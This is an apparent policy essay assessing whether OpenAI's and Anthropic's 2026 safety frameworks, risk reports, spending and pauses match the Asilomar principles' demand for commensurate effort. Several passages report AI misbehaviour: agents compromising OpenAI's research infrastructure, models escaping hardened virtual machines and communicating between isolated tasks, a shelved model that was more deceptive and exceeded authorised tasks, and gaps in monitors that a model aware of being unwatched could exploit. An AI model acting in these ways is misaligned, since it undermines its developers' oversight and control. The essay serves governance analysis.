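Safety regulators often treat such cases very differently. For many years, Dutch planners had a guideline for building near chemical plants and other hazardous sites. It allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that killed 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. Each tenfold increase in deaths required a hundredfold fall in probability. By the same pattern, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 1 in 100 billion, and the second AI system would be 10 million times over it. The guideline didn't cover accidents with fewer than 10 deaths. A separate rule limited each resident's risk to 1 in a million a year, and a risk of one death a year, spread evenly over the whole country, would have met that limit.

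Regulators have practical reasons to be stricter about the large accident. Ten thousand deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a town, while the same number spread over 10,000 years would do neither. People also learn from frequent accidents. After ten years, the first system would have caused ten deaths for engineers to study. The second would have about a 99.9% chance of having caused none, and that chance would be nearly as high if its true risk were several times the estimate. However, the first system's victims lose just as much as the second's. If a regulator spends far more on preventing the rare disaster when the same money could have saved more people from the first system, more people will die on average.

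The wording of the Risks principle supports equal treatment, because it makes effort commensurate with expected impact and the expected number of deaths is the same in both cases. The phrase "especially catastrophic or existential risks" gives large harms more prominence but doesn't change the measure. The word "impact" leaves some room for the Dutch approach, since the destruction of a town is a loss beyond the deaths. A regulator who relied on this would have to count that loss explicitly rather than treat large accidents as worse in themselves. OpenAI's phrase "commensurate with their magnitude" fits the Dutch guideline better than the Asilomar wording does.

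### The EU's acceptance test

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a decision about acceptable risk. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

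Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They can give a range of percentages and costs, or a label such as "moderate". The Code sets no maximum probability or number of deaths, so each developer chooses its own limit and has to justify it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that it had written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these requirements and California's. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The company considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and requires safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". The framework also usefully records the conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid, but it doesn't quantify the risk the company would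 accept.

The tiers are mostly the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds under other names. The top cyber tier has almost the same description as the Critical threshold, which Astra met in September, so OpenAI has to define a higher cyber tier to keep one that Astra hasn't reached.

The Code also classifies harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI has to assess it even though the company had dropped it from its own framework. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

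### What Anthropic's Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The company has to consider the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. It may also argue that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are just as risky. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

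Without this extra check, companies could use the argument about competitors to excuse almost any release. If five companies each release a model that gives attackers the same help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, even though the five models together may be very dangerous.

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. It concerns three dangers: misaligned models (those that act against what their developers or users intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" in its first report to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

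In its August report, Anthropic admitted that its models may significantly help people trying to develop novel biological weapons, but found that they didn't meet its threshold, which it had reworded in May. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" such people, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how likely the worst outcomes of automated research were, but considered them at least plausible if AI became able to do nearly all the work of advancing key fields.

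The report covered an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment risk is very close to the Asilomar idea. It counts the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and breaks it down as

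risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that remains unmitigated.

The company then grades these factors in words. The headings of Anthropic's report include the claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that people are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if it exists. Suppose that such misalignment would cause an expected 100,000 deaths if nobody intervened. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70% gets

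0.01 × 100,000 × 0.3 = 300 expected deaths.

With 10% and 55%, which are also reasonable readings, the result is

0.1 × 100,000 × 0.45 = 4,500.

The death toll is invented, but the fifteenfold gap comes entirely from the wording. Mowshowitz pointed out that the report has no strict definition of "low" or "very low". He agreed that the formula was true but doubted that it was useful, since he didn't know how anyone would measure its terms. He was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Anthropic also had a version of its model Claude review the report, and Claude wrote that senior people had argued for and against raising the rating. Since neither label has a number, it is hard to tell how much they disagreed.

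The report's many numbers mostly describe the models and the monitoring. For example, on a test of old technical problems from inside the company, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Some of these figures could support an estimate of the risk. Anthropic argues that a model planning serious harm would have to make many attempts and that staff would catch at least one. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in 30 is

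1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If a model can tell when it isn't being monitored, however, the attempts aren't independent and the calculation fails. Anthropic's monitors skip steps in which a model doesn't use a tool, and check only samples of some other traffic. Mowshowitz also notes that a second filter, meant to reduce false alarms, discarded most of the real problems in two of the company's tests. To give an estimate with a stated range, Anthropic would have to show how much these weaknesses matter.

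Anthropic's reports explain the risk in detail but don't quantify it in the way the company promised. Its caution about precise numbers is understandable, because a figure such as 0.3% could look like a measurement when it was only someone's opinion, and newspapers would repeat it without the range. But Anthropic could publish a range for each label, as weather forecasters and intelligence agencies do, without claiming more precision than it has.

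### Estimates with numbers

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models and governments required checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

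As a rough minimum, AI would then add

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year

without the protective measures and 100 with them. The measures would prevent about 92% of the added toll, and a government could compare that benefit with their cost. This is the calculation the Risks principle calls for, and it took only a survey. The weakness is that experts who have never seen an AI-assisted epidemic have little to base a probability on. Most of those surveyed also thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. Their estimate of what would follow could still be right.

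SaferAI tried a more detailed method for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers built nine models of different attacks, each divided into steps. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates came partly from human experts, who revised them over several rounds, and partly from language models playing the part of experts. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges, so each model produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let them reach more targets, though how it helped varied between scenarios.

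These risk models include most of the factors that a capability threshold omits, and a critic can see which assumption matters most and replace it. However, the researchers tied their risk estimates to AI models' scores on two sets of hacking problems, one of them Cybench. The estimated risk therefore stops rising once AI models solve nearly all of these problems, even if they continue to improve. Language models that play experts may also share the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them narrows the range of estimates without making them more accurate.

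Cybersecurity is probably the best place to begin modelling risk, because attacks are common and companies can check predictions against insurance claims and police records. There are very few comparable events in biology and none involving a loss of human control over AI, so a model of that last risk would depend almost entirely on judgement.

### Whether existential risk has its own place

Neither the frameworks nor the laws treat existential risk as a separate class with stricter rules. Anthropic names existential threats as an example of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, and California's starts at 51. California's definition therefore puts the death of all 8 billion people in the same class as an accident that kills 51, although the death toll is more than 150 million times as large.

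Both companies take the possibility of extinction or permanent loss of control seriously. The dangers Anthropic describes in the August report include humanity "losing control over civilization entirely". The company also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI assesses loss of control under its governance framework, though most of its tiers for that danger are still exploratory.

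There are good arguments for keeping the two kinds of risk together. Isolation, monitoring and the protection of model weights reduce both, and in many cases a smaller catastrophe would come before extinction. A separate limit on existential risk would also have to be so low that no developer could prove compliance.

But strict proportionality would require far more effort against a danger to everyone than against one to a few thousand people, unless the larger danger were correspondingly less likely. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended scaling policies in 2023, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. With 8 billion people at stake, the expected toll is more than 800 million deaths. His estimate can be consistent with his employer's "low" rating, because he is considering future AI, while the August report covers only models that already existed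 and any harm they might do by corrupting later ones. A company that followed the Risks principle would have to plan for the larger risk too, and it couldn't work out how much to do from a rating of its present models.

The irreversibility of extinction could justify a separate, stricter level even without reliable estimates of probability. A developer can change its thresholds after an accident, as OpenAI set out to do after the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody could do so after human extinction. OpenAI considers whether a harm would be irremediable when it decides which risks to track. Anthropic considers whether sabotage by an AI could "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Irreversibility therefore helps determine which dangers both policies cover, but neither company requires stronger evidence of safety for harms that could end humanity than for other irreversible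 harms.

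## Spending, pauses and changes to the commitments

Under the Importance principle, advanced AI "should" receive commensurate care and resources. Under the stricter Risks principle, catastrophic risks "must" be met with planning and mitigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a few figures about their resources. Both have also had to decide what to do when safety threatened to delay their work, and those decisions show how firmly they hold to their obligations.

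### What the companies spend on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team over the next four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never received close to the promised share.

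The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be 2% of the new total. A fixed effort can't remain commensurate with the change models could bring as they become more powerful.

The 20% that OpenAI estimated for its new monitoring in August 2026 was a share of something else, "the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* likened this to dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models, which overstates it. If a job takes 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, the monitoring takes a sixth of the combined 120. Work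 that OpenAI doesn't monitor adds nothing to the bill. If monitored inference made up a quarter of all the company's computing, the cost would be

0.25 × 20% = 5%

of the total. Monitoring does have one advantage over the 2023 promise, which is that its cost rises with use. If OpenAI runs its most capable models twice as much, it has to spend about twice as much on watching them. But monitoring is a running cost, and it doesn't replace research into problems that nobody has solved.

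Anthropic has described its safety effort mostly in words and staff numbers. In September 2026 its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them (Amodei, 2026). By the end of November it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This probably does more for safety than hiring the same number of new people, since it also takes staff away from making models more capable. But the number is hard to interpret without the size of the workforce, since 100 people are 5% of 2,000 but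 1% of 10,000.

The companies' promises are no more specific. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but "sufficient" is as vague as the principles' "commensurate". GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would cost it little and make it more accountable.

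Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that researchers who evaluate companies' frontier models were struggling with soaring computing costs, and that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

Even complete accounts wouldn't show whether a company's effort was commensurate with the risk, because it could spend a fifth of its budget on safeguards that don't work, though they would show whether safety spending had risen with the danger. Anthropic raised its own ratings of two kinds of risk in 2026, but outsiders can't tell from these scattered figures whether its effort grew by as much.

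### The old promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. According to GovAI, the company described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic included an exception to the rule in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

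Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore always conditional. But pausing was the default, and the company would have had to justify carrying on.

### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 reversed the policy's default, so Anthropic now starts with the measures it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. It also publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The table shows the measures and recommendations Anthropic set out in February for three of the policy's thresholds.

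| If AI can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
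| Greatly accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish reviewed Risk Reports | Make the same argument for every user, including teams backed by leading states, and for malicious insiders |

The two columns are close for known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously. The gap is much wider for AI research, where the recommendation would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to do research that might one day make such security possible.

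Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Its staff understood the old policy to mean that such a declaration would force the company to pause or slow down unless it already had the stronger security. Version 3.0 instead calls for the work in the middle column.

Two kinds of document replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover some internal models as well as public ones. In them, Anthropic has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

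The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about each report. They could conclude that the danger is high and still go ahead if they explain why, but they would need extra approval for any argument that depends heavily on competitors. For the most dangerous capabilities, the duties in the policy are therefore mainly duties to explain decisions.

### Promises that depend on competitors

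Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, though not necessarily to delay in order to do so.

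Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. This may well be the usual situation. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a lead of a few months can hardly claim that its rivals won't catch up soon.

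In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

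OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because it applies only if a competitor has released a dangerous system. The default is also still to strengthen safeguards or stop. But if every developer had such a clause, the others would need safeguards only slightly better than those of the most careless one.

The ARC Evals proposal of 2023 had recommended a clause of this kind, on the condition that a developer using it tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Neither company adopted that condition in full.

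Anthropic's reason for making safety conditional on competitors is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Whether this is right depends on how much activity moves to the others. Suppose a careful company's models cause 2 expected deaths a year, and the same use of a competitor's models would cause 5. If a share *s* of the use moves to the competitor during a pause, the pause increases the toll when

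5 × *s* > 2,

that is, when more than 40% of it moves. This leaves out the effect of the race itself. A leading company that keeps going gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and one that stops may let them slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic argues that it makes up for this by setting an example that others copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well, which is a bad bargain if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

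### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with the ARC Evals proposal, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He said he had never expected safety policies to make a company pause alone, and regretted that the original policy gave the impression of a binding promise to do so.

Part of Karnofsky's case is that the old requirements had become impossible to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then need to protect their weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. Staff had worked hard towards ASL-3, which was difficult but achievable, but they showed much less urgency about a target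 that seemed out of reach.

Karnofsky also worried about the promise's effect on Anthropic's judgement. Everyone knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

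Finally, he expected the evidence to remain ambiguous for a long time, as it had for biological risk since Anthropic activated ASL-3. If a company paused alone then, he feared others would think it was raising a false alarm and carry on.

The point about judgement is the most persuasive, partly because it is uncomfortable for a company's own employee to admit. Anthropic's declaration in November is consistent with this, since the company reported crossing a threshold when it would once have had strong reasons to deny doing so. A critic can use the same declaration to argue the other side, because it was easier to make once it had fewer consequences.

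Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would unilaterally slow its work significantly because of a policy like this, an expectation that has held up less well. Less than six months later, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of the Preparedness Framework, though the delay lasted only weeks.

### GovAI's assessment

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first and became more favourable after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and say why. They preferred the last because they thought an honest account of a company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also liked that the Risk Reports covered internal models, and noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place.

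GovAI's researchers still had serious objections to the change. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies proceeding will draw much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have cost Anthropic money. GovAI therefore thought the change made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Its researchers were less troubled by this than others were, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

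GovAI writes, however, that many people understood the promise as binding, that Anthropic didn't correct them, and that some have lost trust in its commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and they might now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

The "must" in the Risks principle makes this criticism harder to answer. A duty matters most when it is hard to meet, and Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its policy because of what meeting it would require. Anthropic argues that safety for the world as a whole requires this, which may be true. But outsiders would have found this argument easier to believe if an independent body had approved the change. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

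### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back during 2026, mostly without a capability threshold that required it.

| Decision | Reason | Threshold or managers' choice | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, July | Agents had broken into outside and internal systems | Managers' choice | New restrictions on training; the pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI restricts Astra, August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Threshold | Safeguards of a Critical standard |
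| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Managers' choice, based on company standards | No public condition; a later model came out in November |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, November | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Managers' choice | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | Security of the weights and alignment | Managers' choice | At least six weeks, with a possible extension in January |

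OpenAI's July pause began on the 20th. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company shut down the service that runs training tasks in separate compartments after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release stopped for two weeks. Fortune (2026) distinguishes this response to the incident from the later restrictions on Astra, which responded to evidence about the model's abilities.

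The restrictions on Astra did more to shift computing power to other models than to reduce its total use. In the week after 7 August, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. These changes would cancel out if Astra-class models had been using about 23% of the chips beforehand, since 0.23 × 59.2% and 0.77 × 17.2% are nearly equal. A capability threshold should work this way, restricting the dangerous model and leaving the rest alone. But it also means that a company can say it has "paused training" while using as much computing power as before.

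In October OpenAI described the stronger defences it was using as it resumed frontier training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates separate computers), reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI at least tested the new barriers with the kind of system that had got through the old ones, but it decided for itself when the barriers were strong enough.

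OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are faults in the model's behaviour, which capability thresholds don't cover because they concern what a model is able to do. A company that looked only at capability would have had no reason to treat GPT-6.1 Astra differently from the Astra model it had already released.

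Anthropic announced several decisions on 30 November, and some coverage confused them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six-week delay to the release of a finished model, but Amodei gave that figure for the training of the next one. The pause on general release has no fixed length, and Amodei wrote that it would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

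The words "we believe" show that Anthropic sets the standard. In Version 3.0, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for ASL-3, but doesn't specify how much better they must be for a more capable model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the purpose of the training delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei said the delay was not a response to any security incident. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, but he gave no test for judging that progress.

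Managers who are free to choose can respond to dangers that nobody wrote into a policy, as OpenAI did in July, but they can also resume whenever they like. A written threshold is meant to make a company pause when it doesn't want to, and a pause its managers wanted anyway doesn't show whether they would accept that. Anthropic was also well placed to wait, having raised $81 billion in its share sale earlier in the month. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement.

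### How much the delays achieve

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, looked instead at how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. In the group's model, postponing the training run delays them by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the postponement.

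Both could be right, because a company can fall six weeks behind its competitors without delaying dangerous capabilities by six weeks. The model also relies on many uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Amodei delayed the run mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, so if Anthropic uses the time well, the delay could reduce the risk even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

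Lifland expects another of Anthropic's decisions to have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If Anthropic continued to do this while AI was taking over AI research, the forecasting model predicts median delays of about two weeks in AI becoming able to fully automate that research and about four weeks in its becoming able to do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants a law that imposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

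Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This closely resembles the rule that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, except that it would bind every company. The proposal fits Anthropic's argument about collective action and partly addresses GovAI's complaint that the company wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation. Lifland supports giving the government this power but would rather slow AI down by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators can measure computing power, whereas a decision to block a model would depend on uncertain risk assessments that companies already struggle with.
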